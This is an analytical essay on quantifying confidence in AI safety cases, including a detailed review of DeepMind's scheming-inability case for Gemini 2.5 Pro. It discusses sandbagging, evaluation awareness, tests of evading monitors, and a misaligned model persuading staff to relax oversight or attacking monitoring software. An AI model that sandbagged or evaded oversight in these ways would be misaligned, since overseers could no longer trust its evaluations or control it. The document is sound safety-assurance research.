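Applying the rules requires P(C|E), the probability of the claim given the evidence, for each claim that rests directly on evidence. If the claim is that a model scored below the pass mark and the evidence is a checked test report, Barrett and colleagues would set this probability to 1. It is harder to set for forecasts, such as whether a company would follow its emergency shutdown procedure.

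The Delphi method is a common way to obtain forecasts from experts. Each member of a panel gives an estimate, sees a summary of the others' answers, and revises the estimate over several rounds. Human panels are hard to reproduce, so Barrett and colleagues replaced the people with copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They created 50 "experts" and gave them 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The panel continued for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers changed less between rounds.

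They first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions appeared after the model's training data ended in October 2023, and their answers were known by the time of the experiment. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters and was better calibrated on these questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The human forecasters had the advantage that they could follow the news until each question closed, because the comparison used their last forecasts before then.

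The panel then estimated the probability that each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template was justified. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the concern that a model might scheme and get around fine-tuning, was 19%. Over ten repeats of the whole procedure, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

Barrett and colleagues see this consistency as a benefit of the method. It shows that the procedure is repeatable, but a panel can give the same wrong answer ten times. All 50 experts are the same model, trained on the same data, so they share its blind spots. When Barrett and colleagues turned off the randomness in the model's output, they found the answers too similar, which suggests that much of the panel's variety came from chance rather than different knowledge. Giving more weight to experts who rarely change their minds is also questionable, because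 members of a Delphi panel are meant to learn from one another.

The success on Metaculus questions also does not carry over to the defeaters. Metaculus questions have deadlines and definite answers, unlike "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed", which is almost certainly true if read literally. The model might have been estimating how plausible each sentence sounded, which would explain why seven very different doubts received such similar numbers. The 19% for scheming deserves particular caution because the model's training data predates most published experiments on the subject.

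GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and much more capable models have replaced it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well current models can forecast. A newer model might do better, but 50 copies of it would still miss the same things. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving the panel the evidence from the safety case and combining the panel with human experts. The experts would help more if they had information the model lacked, such as how the developer had behaved during earlier incidents.

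Putting these estimates into the propagation rules would leave very little confidence in the top claim. If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them was justified would be about 0.03%. Without assuming independence, that chance could still be at most 27%, because the panel gave one defeater a probability of 73%. Barrett and colleagues use the estimates to decide which doubts to investigate first, where a rough number is much less risky than in a decision about release.

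### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory

Both propagation rules treat a claim as unsupported if any of its parts is false, whereas a Bayesian network can allow for partial support. Each node in the network is an uncertain statement, and each arrow shows that one statement affects the probability of another. A table at each node lists its probability for every combination of the statements that feed into it. Diemert illustrates one version of the method with the claim that the temperature will drop below freezing overnight, supported by historical records (0.7) and a predictive model (0.9). The expert judges that losing the records would reduce belief in the claim by 30%, that losing the model would reduce it by 80%, and that the claim has a 20% chance of being false even with both. The resulting confidence is 0.67. Multiplying 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 would give only 0.50, because multiplication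 assumes the claim has no support if either source fails. A network can also include a common cause, such as one team being responsible for several safeguards. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a network that draws on a causal analysis of hazards as well as the structure of the safety argument. However, experts have to supply more numbers for a Bayesian network. Diemert's example needs five for a single step, and experts on frontier AI would have little data to help them choose.

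Dempster-Shafer theory addresses a different weakness. A single probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. An expert might give a claim 0.5 because she has strong evidence on both sides or none at all. The theory instead uses two numbers. Belief measures how far the evidence supports the claim, and plausibility measures how far the evidence leaves the claim possible. With no evidence, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1. With strong but evenly balanced evidence, both are close to 0.5. This suits a claim such as "the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", where the main difficulty is ignorance. In one recent version that Diemert describes, an expert rates how acceptable a claim is and how certain she is of that rating, each on a five-point scale. She also specifies how the truth or falsity of each sub-claim affects the claim above it. Converting the ratings into numbers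 takes care, because an earlier survey found that people do not space the points on such scales evenly. A board given a belief of 0.2 and a plausibility of 0.9 can see that the evidence is thin, but it still has to decide how much ignorance it can accept.

### Implausible results and sceptical practitioners

More elaborate mathematics has not made these methods reliable. For NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, and two used other methods. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples that the inventors had published. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's summary of the results, all 12 methods could produce implausible answers.

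Graydon and Holloway also knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. The inventors usually presented an example in which the answer looked reasonable, rather than testing their methods with controlled experiments or against historical cases. Such an example shows only that a method's result can match its inventor's existing judgment.

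Practitioners are mostly sceptical too. Of the 19 whom Diemert interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive one. The other five had no opinion or gave unclear answers. One interviewee said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". Others worried that a few numbers could not capture the detail of an argument, or that two assessors would enter different values and get different results. One thought that a system might become harder to defend to a regulator if the developer claimed, say, 86% confidence that it would not harm anyone.

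These interviews are better evidence about why engineers avoid the methods than about whether the methods work. Only two of the 19 interviewees had used a quantitative method on a real system. One had the positive opinion and the other's opinion was unclear, so none of the 13 critics was known to have used one. The person who liked Bayesian networks found that experts could give useful estimates when they had an initial figure to react to. Diemert recruited the interviewees through professional contacts, so the proportions may not hold for safety engineers in general.

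Diemert's own proposal, Certus, tries to address some of the objections by letting assessors use phrases such as "very high belief" instead of exact numbers. Software combines these phrases using rules the assessors choose. This avoids suggesting that anyone can tell 86% confidence from 87%, but two assessors can still disagree about whether their belief is high or very high.

### Using the numbers for comparison

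Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the 12 methods failed because their inventors used probability both to check whether an argument holds together and to measure how far to believe it. Probability is poorly suited to the first task. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers check soundness separately and calculate probabilities only for cases that pass. This should prevent some absurd results, such as a high score for an argument with an invalid step. When they replied in 2022, however, Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tried their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

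The soundness condition also excludes most of the frontier AI examples so far. The cyber template is not sound because it has unresolved defeaters and an untested assumption, so the calculation for the 7-day claim can only illustrate the arithmetic.

Even for a sound case, Bloomfield and Rushby attach little value to the final number. They recommend these calculations mainly for less critical systems, where a developer may want to know how much confidence it would lose by collecting less evidence. They also use them to track the weak parts of an argument, and their software can colour claims red, amber or green using thresholds set by the user. In slides presented for NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield says the purpose is to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict".

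The 7-day claim shows how such a comparison might work. Suppose the developer can afford to raise confidence in one of the three sub-claims by 0.1. Under the product rule, improving the monitoring raises the result from 0.43 to 0.50, while improving the shutdown procedure or the revision process raises it to 0.49 or 0.48. Monitoring is the best choice as long as it is the weakest of the three, even if 0.6 is not exactly right. The lower bound cannot be used to make this choice, because it rises by 0.1 whichever sub-claim the developer improves.

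Comparing the scores of two different safety cases is much less reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the causes of low scores apply uniformly, so relative scores are still meaningful. This is reasonable for two versions of one argument with the same parts. But if one developer divides its case into 20 parts and another into 60, the second will probably score lower even if its evidence is better. A regulator who ranked the two models by these scores could favour the developer that had examined its argument less closely.

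## Supporting one claim with several lines of argument

When a claim depends on every part of the argument beneath it, each extra part lowers confidence in the claim. An extra argument leg should raise confidence, because each leg is meant to support the claim on its own.

### Why engineers add a second leg

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) compares separate lines of argument for a claim, called legs, with backup equipment. If a reactor has two protection systems and either can shut it down, the reactor is in danger only when both fail. Similarly, a reviewer given two legs of argument should accept a false claim only if both mislead her.

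The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station used two lines of argument to support a claim about how often the software in its main protection system would fail. One concerned the quality of the design process, and the other assessed the finished system directly. A British defence standard suggests pairing a logical proof with statistical testing. Sometimes the two arguments come from separate teams analysing the same evidence. This protects against one team's mistakes but not against a fault in the evidence.

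A second leg is particularly useful when the doubt about the first comes from an assumption. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without failing. This justifies 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided the tests represent real use. If the engineers are only 99% sure of that, and treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, their doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind cannot bring that doubt below 1%. Similarly, another thousand hacking puzzles would not reduce a developer's doubt about whether such puzzles resemble real attacks.

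### Two legs with a shared cause of failure

Bloomfield and Littlewood call two lines of argument, or legs, independent if, for example, each alone gives 90% confidence in a claim and together they give 99%. Each leg has a 10% chance of failing to establish the claim, so the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Now suppose that half of each leg's doubt comes from a single cause that would defeat both, such as a 5% chance that the model sandbagged in every test. When this cause is absent, each leg must have about a 5.3% chance of failing for its own reasons, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10. The chance that both legs fail is then

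P(both fail) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

The remaining doubt is 5.3%, over five times what it would be if the legs were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third leg that is also vulnerable to sandbagging would reduce the doubt only to 5.0%, while halving the chance of sandbagging would reduce it to 2.8%. A developer that already has two capability evaluations may therefore gain more by checking for sandbagging than by running a third evaluation.

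Bloomfield and Littlewood reach a similar result with a model that separates doubt about assumptions from doubt about evidence. Each leg has a 10% chance of a false assumption, and even if its assumption is true, the evidence leaves 10% doubt. One leg alone gives 81% confidence. The benefit of a second depends on the chance that both assumptions are false:

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
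|---|---|
| 1%, as if they were independent | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10%, so they are always false together | 81% |

These figures cannot exceed 90%, because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously give two valid legs no more credit than one. If they instead assume that two valid legs make the claim certain, the figure for independent assumptions is 97.2%. They think this may be unrealistically optimistic, but the choice of how much credit to give two valid legs affects the result about as much as the dependence between the legs does.

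Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that legs are often independent. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real use, they understand the system less well than they thought. They should then also trust their formal specification less, even though it belongs to the other leg. In theory, engineers could do better than with independent legs by choosing a second leg that is strong where the first is weak. But Bloomfield and Littlewood think a leg restricted to safer assumptions would probably need more evidence.

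### How much a second piece of evidence adds

Multiplying doubts can mislead a reviewer even when the legs are independent, because it counts her starting belief twice. Suppose she is already 80% confident that a model lacks some skill, perhaps because its predecessor did, and either of two independent tests would alone raise her confidence to 90%. Multiplying the two 10% doubts gives 1%, or 99% confidence after both tests, but Bayes' rule gives only about 95%. Each test multiplies her odds by 2.25, so they rise from 4:1 to 9:1 after the first test and about 20:1 after the second.

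Bayes' rule also gives a formula for what a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds for someone who already knows the first, E₁:

P(C | E₁, E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which E₂ changes her confidence in the claim C. It is large when she would expect the second result if the claim were true, but would not expect it from the first result alone. If the first result already made the second almost certain, the factor is close to 1 and the second result barely changes her confidence.

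In the earlier example of a hacking test, a low score raised a reviewer's confidence that a model lacked a skill from 0.5 to 0.70. The chance of a low score was 0.95 for a model without the skill and 0.4 for a capable one. Suppose the developer now runs a second test, and the model gets another low score. If the model really lacks the skill, the chance of this is again 0.95. If it is capable, the chance depends on whether whatever spoiled the first test would also spoil the second:

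| Chance that a capable model scores low again | Confidence after both tests |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (the causes are unrelated) | 0.85 |
| 0.9 (the causes are mostly shared) | 0.71 |
| 1 (the same cause always spoils both) | 0.69 |

In the last row, a second low score slightly reduces her confidence. A model without the skill has a 5% chance of a lucky high score, but a model that always sandbags never gets one, so a second low score is slightly more likely if the model is sandbagging.

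### When supportive evidence lowers confidence

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) found the same effect using a Bayesian network that models a safety system in more detail. The claim is again that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, the system handles 4,602 demands without a failure, according to a test oracle that judges whether each output is right. In the verification leg, engineers prove that the program meets its specification.

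The oracle may be faulty and the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a faulty oracle never detects a failure and that any program passes verification against a wrong specification. They also expect the two errors to occur together more often than chance would suggest. With a positive association of this kind, they calculate the following doubts about the claim:

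| Chance that the oracle is correct (same for the specification) | Verification alone | Testing alone | Both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 60% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| 40% | 23% | 20% | 19% |

In the first row, adding verification to testing reduces the doubt from 7.4% to 6.2%, whereas multiplying the two doubts would give 0.9%. Even if the errors were unrelated, Littlewood and Wright's formula would give about 3%. This is still well above 0.9%, partly because their imaginary expert was already 79% confident before seeing any evidence.

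They also give a more encouraging example, in which each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%. They describe the association between the errors as slightly more positive than before, but their figures imply a negative one. The oracle has a 71% chance of being correct if the specification is wrong and a 38% chance if the specification is right. With a positive association of the same size, their formula gives about 9% doubt. The large reduction in doubt therefore depends on the legs compensating for each other's weaknesses, and a developer would have to demonstrate that they do.

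In another example, adding a second leg lowers the expert's confidence, even though that leg supports the claim on its own. She starts with 80.0% confidence in the claim. Successful verification alone would raise it to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, her confidence is 96.7%, so adding verification to the tests increases her doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%.

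This happens because the example assumes that a program passes verification less than 1% of the time if the specification is correct, and always if the specification is wrong. A pass therefore raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. A wrong specification usually goes with a faulty oracle, so she also trusts the tests less.

Favourable evidence can sometimes lower confidence in a claim even when only one line of argument supports it. In one case, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a faulty test oracle becomes a plausible explanation for such a perfect record.

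Littlewood and Wright found these cases by numerical search, and they acknowledge that real experts might never hold such beliefs. One case requires an expert to be nearly certain initially that the specification is correct. They found no example in which adding tests to verification lowered confidence, though in one example confidence rose by less than 0.01 percentage points. They show that favourable evidence can lower confidence, but not how often it does.

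If a new frontier model writes better software than its predecessor but does worse on every hacking test, a reviewer should probably suspect that the tests are flawed or that the model did not try its hardest before concluding that it is worse at hacking.

### DeepMind's two capabilities

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro offers a real example of alternative legs. Phuong and colleagues published it in 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Its top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had objectives its developers did not intend. The main concern is scheming, in which a model pursues such objectives covertly. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the argument has two branches:

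1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to evade oversight, and the case sets the required level at that of the best humans. Situational awareness means knowing facts about itself and its deployment, and being able to use them. The case requires only a basic level of this.
2. The model lacks at least one of these capabilities. The evidence is its poor performance on five evaluations of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

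If the first branch is right, DeepMind only has to show that one capability is missing. "The model lacks stealth" and "the model lacks situational awareness" are then two legs supporting the same conclusion.

The reviewers object that one capability may be enough to cause severe harm. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might find everything it needs to know in its prompt. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or cause harm openly with the approval of the people around it. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both capabilities. They cite the Declare guidance on using CAE, which discourages "either/or" arguments because adequate confidence often requires both sub-claims.

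The disagreement has a large effect on the numbers. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and the two judgements are independent:

- If severe harm needs both capabilities, the model is safe unless it has both. Her confidence is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%.
- If either capability is enough, the model is safe only if it lacks both. Her confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.
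- If she thinks there is an 80% chance that harm needs both, her confidence is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 95.4%.

In the last case, her total doubt is 4.6 percentage points, of which 3.8 come from the possibility that one capability is enough to cause severe harm. She could not estimate how likely that is by testing the model further. She would need evidence about how severe harm happens, including whether people have caused it without any special talent for concealment.

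The example of a model that persuades staff to relax oversight directly challenges the premise that harm needs both capabilities. The prompt example challenges it less clearly, because a model that can read about its situation and use what it reads arguably has situational awareness, at least while the prompt is there. If so, the premise stands, but the example still casts doubt on the second branch, because DeepMind tested the model without the prompts, memory and tools it might have when deployed.

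### The case for keeping alternative legs

Requiring a model to lack both situational awareness and stealth is safer, but such a case is harder to sustain. Developers want models to understand their circumstances because this makes them more useful as agents, and the reviewers point out that developers will be working to add many of the abilities that could undermine the case. A case that requires both absences fails as soon as a model gains basic situational awareness, even if strong evidence shows that the model is still poor at concealment. With alternative legs, the developer could continue to rely on the stealth leg while investigating.

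The stricter form also discards information. If experts have good reasons to think that severe harm requires both capabilities, a reviewer who ignores them will underestimate the model's safety. In the example, she would report 81% when her own beliefs justify 95.4%. A regulator may prefer the lower figure because it does not depend on a contested premise, but the developer can report both figures and explain the difference.

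Alternative legs seem acceptable if the premise that makes either leg sufficient appears as a claim with its own evidence, so that a reviewer can challenge it, and if each leg is strong enough to justify the decision alone. The second leg then provides a margin of safety. With two weak legs, the case would depend entirely on the hope that they fail for different reasons.

The guidance against either/or arguments is most persuasive when a developer wants to combine two weak legs. In DeepMind's case, the reviewers judged that the evaluations only weakly supported the claim that the model lacks either capability at the level that matters in deployment. Neither leg appears strong enough to support the top claim alone.

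### Assumptions that the legs share

The figure of 99% also assumes that the two judgements are independent, which is hard to believe here. Both legs assume that the tests drew out the model's full ability and that the model did not sandbag. DeepMind itself acknowledged these doubts about both sets of evaluations. If half of each leg's doubt comes from such a shared cause, the figures become:

| | Independent | Half of each doubt shared |
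|---|---|---|
| Severe harm needs both capabilities | 99% | 94.7% |
| Either capability is enough | 81% | 85.3% |
| 80% chance that harm needs both | 95.4% | 92.8% |

The shared cause lowers confidence in the first row because both legs tend to fail together. It raises confidence in the second row, where one failure is enough to defeat the argument, because the argument fails in fewer cases overall when failures coincide. An either/or argument therefore benefits most from assuming independence, and anyone making one has the strongest reason to justify that assumption.

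Sandbagging may be an even worse problem than this table suggests. A model needs some situational awareness to realise that a low score is in its interest, and some stealth to fail convincingly. The safety case has to rule out a model that has both capabilities, but such a model is also the most able to hide them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with both capabilities has a 10% chance of a low score on each set of tests, independently. It would score low on both 1% of the time. If a model without the capabilities always scores low, two low scores are 100 times as likely from that model as from the one with them. But if the model with the capabilities also has a 50% chance of sandbagging on both sets, it scores low on both 50.5% of the time, and two low scores are only about twice as likely from the model without them.

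Whether a model can sandbag selectively depends partly on evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. A model that cannot tell tests from real work would have to hide its abilities all the time, and its users would probably notice. DeepMind listed evaluation awareness as one possible reason for misleading results on both branches. The reviewers, writing in April 2026, still found no argument for ruling out sandbagging, no technique to counter it, and no analysis of how it would change the conclusion.

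They found a gap in the argument that would remain even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had made an honest effort throughout the tests. They do not report that the model recognised the tests or deliberately failed them.

DeepMind cannot use the model's low scores for situational awareness to show that it was unable to recognise the tests, because the scores are reliable only if the model did not recognise them. It needs other evidence, and the reviewers mention interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings, and techniques for drawing out hidden abilities. They also warn that tests of stealth will work only for a limited time, because a sufficiently stealthy model will defeat them. Each time a developer uses these tests on a more capable model, it therefore has to explain why they still work.

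Lines of argument can also fail together because the same people or tools produced their evidence. If one team designs both sets of tests, it may make the same mistake in each about how the model will be used. If the developer uses the model to write the tests or grade the answers, one fault in the model could affect all the evidence. The reviewers raise a related concern that when AI systems help write the software that monitors later AI systems, a misaligned model could attack the monitoring.

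Similar tests can also make a single leg look stronger than it is. Nine of DeepMind's 11 situational awareness tests depend on the model noticing that it has to change a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers estimate that the suite contains only about three distinct tests. The formula for a second piece of evidence implies that once a reviewer has seen the model fail eight such tests, a ninth failure adds little evidence.

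A different kind of leg may help more. For example, a developer could deny the model permission to change production systems and argue that it cannot sabotage them, whatever its abilities. This leg does not depend on the model trying its best on capability tests. However, if the developer checks the restrictions by asking the model to break through them, a sandbagging model could fail on purpose, which would leave both legs in doubt.

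### Recording what the legs have in common

None of the usual diagrams makes it easy to see which assumptions two lines of argument, or "legs", share. Core GSN cannot mark two legs as alternatives. An author could attach a shared assumption to the goal above both legs, but a claim such as "the model did not sandbag" needs evidence, and GSN does not allow evidence beneath an assumption.

In CAE, the author can put the claim in the chart and support it. However, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a CAE argument as a tree, whose branches do not rejoin. An assumption that two legs share therefore appears once in each branch, with nothing to connect the copies. The reviewers of DeepMind's case annotated its chart this way. They gave the doubt about sandbagging different labels on the stealth and situational awareness branches, and explained in the text that the underlying issue was the same.

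The separate copies can cause mistakes. In Assurance 2.0, if a reviewer attaches the sandbagging defeater to the stealth leg but forgets the other leg, the claim above still counts as true, because one true alternative is enough. In eliminative argumentation, a map with eight doubts might count sandbagging twice, once for each leg. If the developer eliminates the other six, the score is 6|8, and readers can't tell from it that one unresolved doubt defeats the whole argument.

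Bayesian networks can represent the connection directly. Littlewood and Wright's network has an arrow from the specification to the oracle, so an error in one changes the probability of an error in the other. Even this simplified model of two legs needs 12 numbers to describe an expert's beliefs. A reviewer also cannot produce it by joining two networks that other people built for the separate legs. Littlewood and Wright found no standard way to join them, because someone has to work out how the legs affect each other.

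A simpler remedy is to take the shared assumption out of the legs and state it once as a separate claim. The argument then needs that claim and at least one leg to hold. In the example with half of each doubt shared, confidence in the shared claim is 0.95. If it is true, the chance that at least one leg succeeds is 1 − 0.053², or about 0.997. The product is 94.7%, the same result as before. A defeater attached to the shared claim now affects the whole argument, and the developer can see from the lower figure, 0.95, that its effort should go to the shared claim.

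A reviewer can find candidates for shared claims by listing the assumptions behind each leg in a table. For DeepMind's two legs and a hypothetical third that relies on restricted permissions, it might begin like this:

| Assumption | Stealth leg | Situational awareness leg | Permissions leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | Yes | Yes | Only if the model tested the restrictions |
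| The model did not sandbag | Yes | Yes | Only if the model tested the restrictions |
| Results for the model alone apply to the deployed system | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff will not grant extra permissions under pressure | No | No | Yes |

Bloomfield and Littlewood's reasoning suggests another question she can ask about each pair of legs, which is how much she would still trust one if she learned that the other had failed. If her confidence would fall sharply, she should not multiply the doubts. She should instead identify the kind of failure she had in mind, because it may involve an assumption missing from the table.

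She may still overlook a cause that nobody in the field has recognised. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world checked one another's work but still overestimated how accurate their measurements were.

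## What reviewers found when they applied these methods

Outside reviewers found other problems in DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro besides the either/or argument. Their review is a rare public example of applying Assurance 2.0 to a developer's safety case for its own model, so it gives some idea of what the method adds and how much effort it takes.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, although some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team relied on published documents.

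*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes seven steps:

1. The reviewers studied safety cases, CAE and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each of them read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. They examined the purpose and scope of the case, compared it with the rules of CAE and checked its logic.
4. They built a model of the system that the case was meant to cover.
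5. They brainstormed ways in which such a system could cause severe harm, and developed four of them.
6. In parallel, some weighed the test evidence while others looked for counter-examples and read the literature that DeepMind had cited.
7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion.

The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of a developer arguing that it was safe. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the case was only research, several of the criticisms describe what a deployment version would need. But people who read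 the model card could easily take the case as a reason for releasing the model, so the deployment standard seems fair.

### A broad claim about an undefined system

DeepMind's top claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, while most of the text discusses only harm through scheming. The wording also varies in strength, from "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract to "could not" in the chart. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, which makes oversight essential to the argument.

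DeepMind did not define severe harm in the case. Elsewhere it describes severe harm as an incident that significantly harms humanity, and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers could not assess the claim without a threshold, so they chose their own: a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind also did not specify which system the claim was about. The reviewers' model of the system has 11 components, including stored memory, permissions and monitors, but DeepMind's evaluations mainly tested one of them, the language model. This matters particularly for situational awareness, because a model that starts each test without information about its surroundings may score badly, then accumulate a great deal of it in the notes it keeps over a month of real work.

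"Internal deployment" was also unclear. It could mean within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. To decide how rigorous the case should be, the reviewers asked three questions from established safety engineering: how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and whether anyone could control it once it began. Their answers pointed to a high-criticality system, for which the car and aviation industries would require their most demanding assurance.

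DeepMind applied the case to the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but did not link that period to anything measurable. If the period began when the case appeared in May 2025, it ended in September 2025. The reviewers, writing in April 2026, cite no newer version for a later model.

They also found many breaches of the CAE rules, including undefined terms, missing warrants and evidence attached directly to claims. Some would be easy to fix by adding a definition. A more serious breach concerns the claim that the stealth tests reflect the ability a model would need for real scheming. DeepMind supports this claim with materials that describe the tests, but doesn't explain why a model that fails them would also fail to deceive the staff of a large company.

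### Twenty defeaters, half of them already known

Two reviewers looked for defeaters in every element of the argument. Each took one branch, and then they criticised each other's work. They listed 20 defeaters and marked 10 of them as already noted by DeepMind. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that it had few human results to compare with the model's, that a model may act too fast for its overseers, and that commercial pressure may weaken oversight.

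The reviewers' main contribution on those 10 doubts was to attach each one to a particular claim and insist that DeepMind deal with it. DeepMind had called its defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers presume that DeepMind accepted them as residual doubts, but found no estimate of the risks or explanation of why they were acceptable.

One of the new defeaters concerns expert opinion. DeepMind cites two sources as evidence of a consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers read both and found that one describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about its training. This supports the idea that scheming requires some awareness, but doesn't establish how much. The other source also discusses forms of misalignment that require no awareness. Anyone could have discovered this by checking the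 citations, although DeepMind's chart helped by showing exactly which claim the sources had to support.

### Accidents as counter-examples

DeepMind's argument about stealth starts from the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind infers that a misaligned model under similar oversight would have to match the best humans at concealment. The chart lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for the starting claim. When the reviewers looked for these, they found a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees.

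They offer two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody had the access needed to make a damaging change, and the usual controls failed to stop it even though no expert had concealed it.

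The CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample to DeepMind's starting claim as written. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its losses were less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

Overseers who approve a damaging change made by mistake may also approve the same change made on purpose, in which case a model would not need exceptional stealth to get it past them. The two events may therefore be relevant to DeepMind's case, even though both were accidents and the case concerns a model that intends harm. Instead of objecting that they were accidents, DeepMind could answer better by showing that its own controls would catch such a change, perhaps because it releases updates gradually. It would then have to describe and test those controls, which would turn much of the inability argument into a control argument.

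The reviewers' analysis of how harm might occur challenges the same claim. In some of their scenarios, safeguards weaken gradually, either because a misaligned model undermines them or because staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems. In others, the model causes harm directly, sometimes after an employee mistakenly gives it too much access. Several of these scenarios require neither stealth nor situational awareness.

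The team brainstormed the scenarios and rated their plausibility by judgement. The scenarios give good reason to think that DeepMind's list of threats is incomplete, but they are weak evidence of how likely severe harm is. At one point the reviewers also mistakenly write that DeepMind requires top human-level ability in both stealth and situational awareness, when the situational awareness it requires is only basic. This exaggerates how far the required level of awareness could fall if prompts and memory supplied some of it.

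### How strongly the tests support the claims

Two reviewers weighed the test results using the idea behind confirmation measures, but they gave their judgements in words, on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
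| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The evidence is stronger on how Gemini 2.5 Pro performed in the tests than on what it could do in use. In the most informative stealth tests, the model had to cover its tracks or get forbidden content past a monitoring system. These were informative because a stealthy model should have done better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A test of long-term strategic rule-breaking was less informative because a model could also fail it by planning badly. Similarly, a model could fail the situational awareness tests because it used its tools badly or gave up too soon.

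The reviewers interpret two of the five stealth tests inconsistently. In one appendix, they judge the results about as likely under other explanations as under DeepMind's claim, so the results carry little weight. In another, they count the same results as weak evidence against the claim. Numerical estimates would have exposed this inconsistency, but the reviewers chose not to report any. They thought that the estimates would be too subjective, that the tests overlapped too much, and that the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing.

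The reviewers thought weighing the evidence was valuable because it made them look at the tests from several angles. However, they found the outputs "not directly useful" and recommend the exercise only if time permits, whereas Assurance 2.0 treats it as essential. They don't specify whether "moderate" would pass Assurance 2.0's threshold.

The reviewers did not assess confidence in the top claim because the case was not sound and still had open defeaters. They recommend that developers state how confident they are in their top claim or, failing that, which parts of the case they consider weakest.

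Stopping there follows the method. After four person-months of work, however, a board would know that DeepMind had not justified its claim, and why, but not how likely the claim was to be true. Most frontier AI cases will probably have open defeaters for some time, so boards that rely on this method should expect the same kind of answer.

### The three counter-cases

The counter-cases are arguments that DeepMind has not given enough reason to rule out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro, not predictions that the model will cause it.

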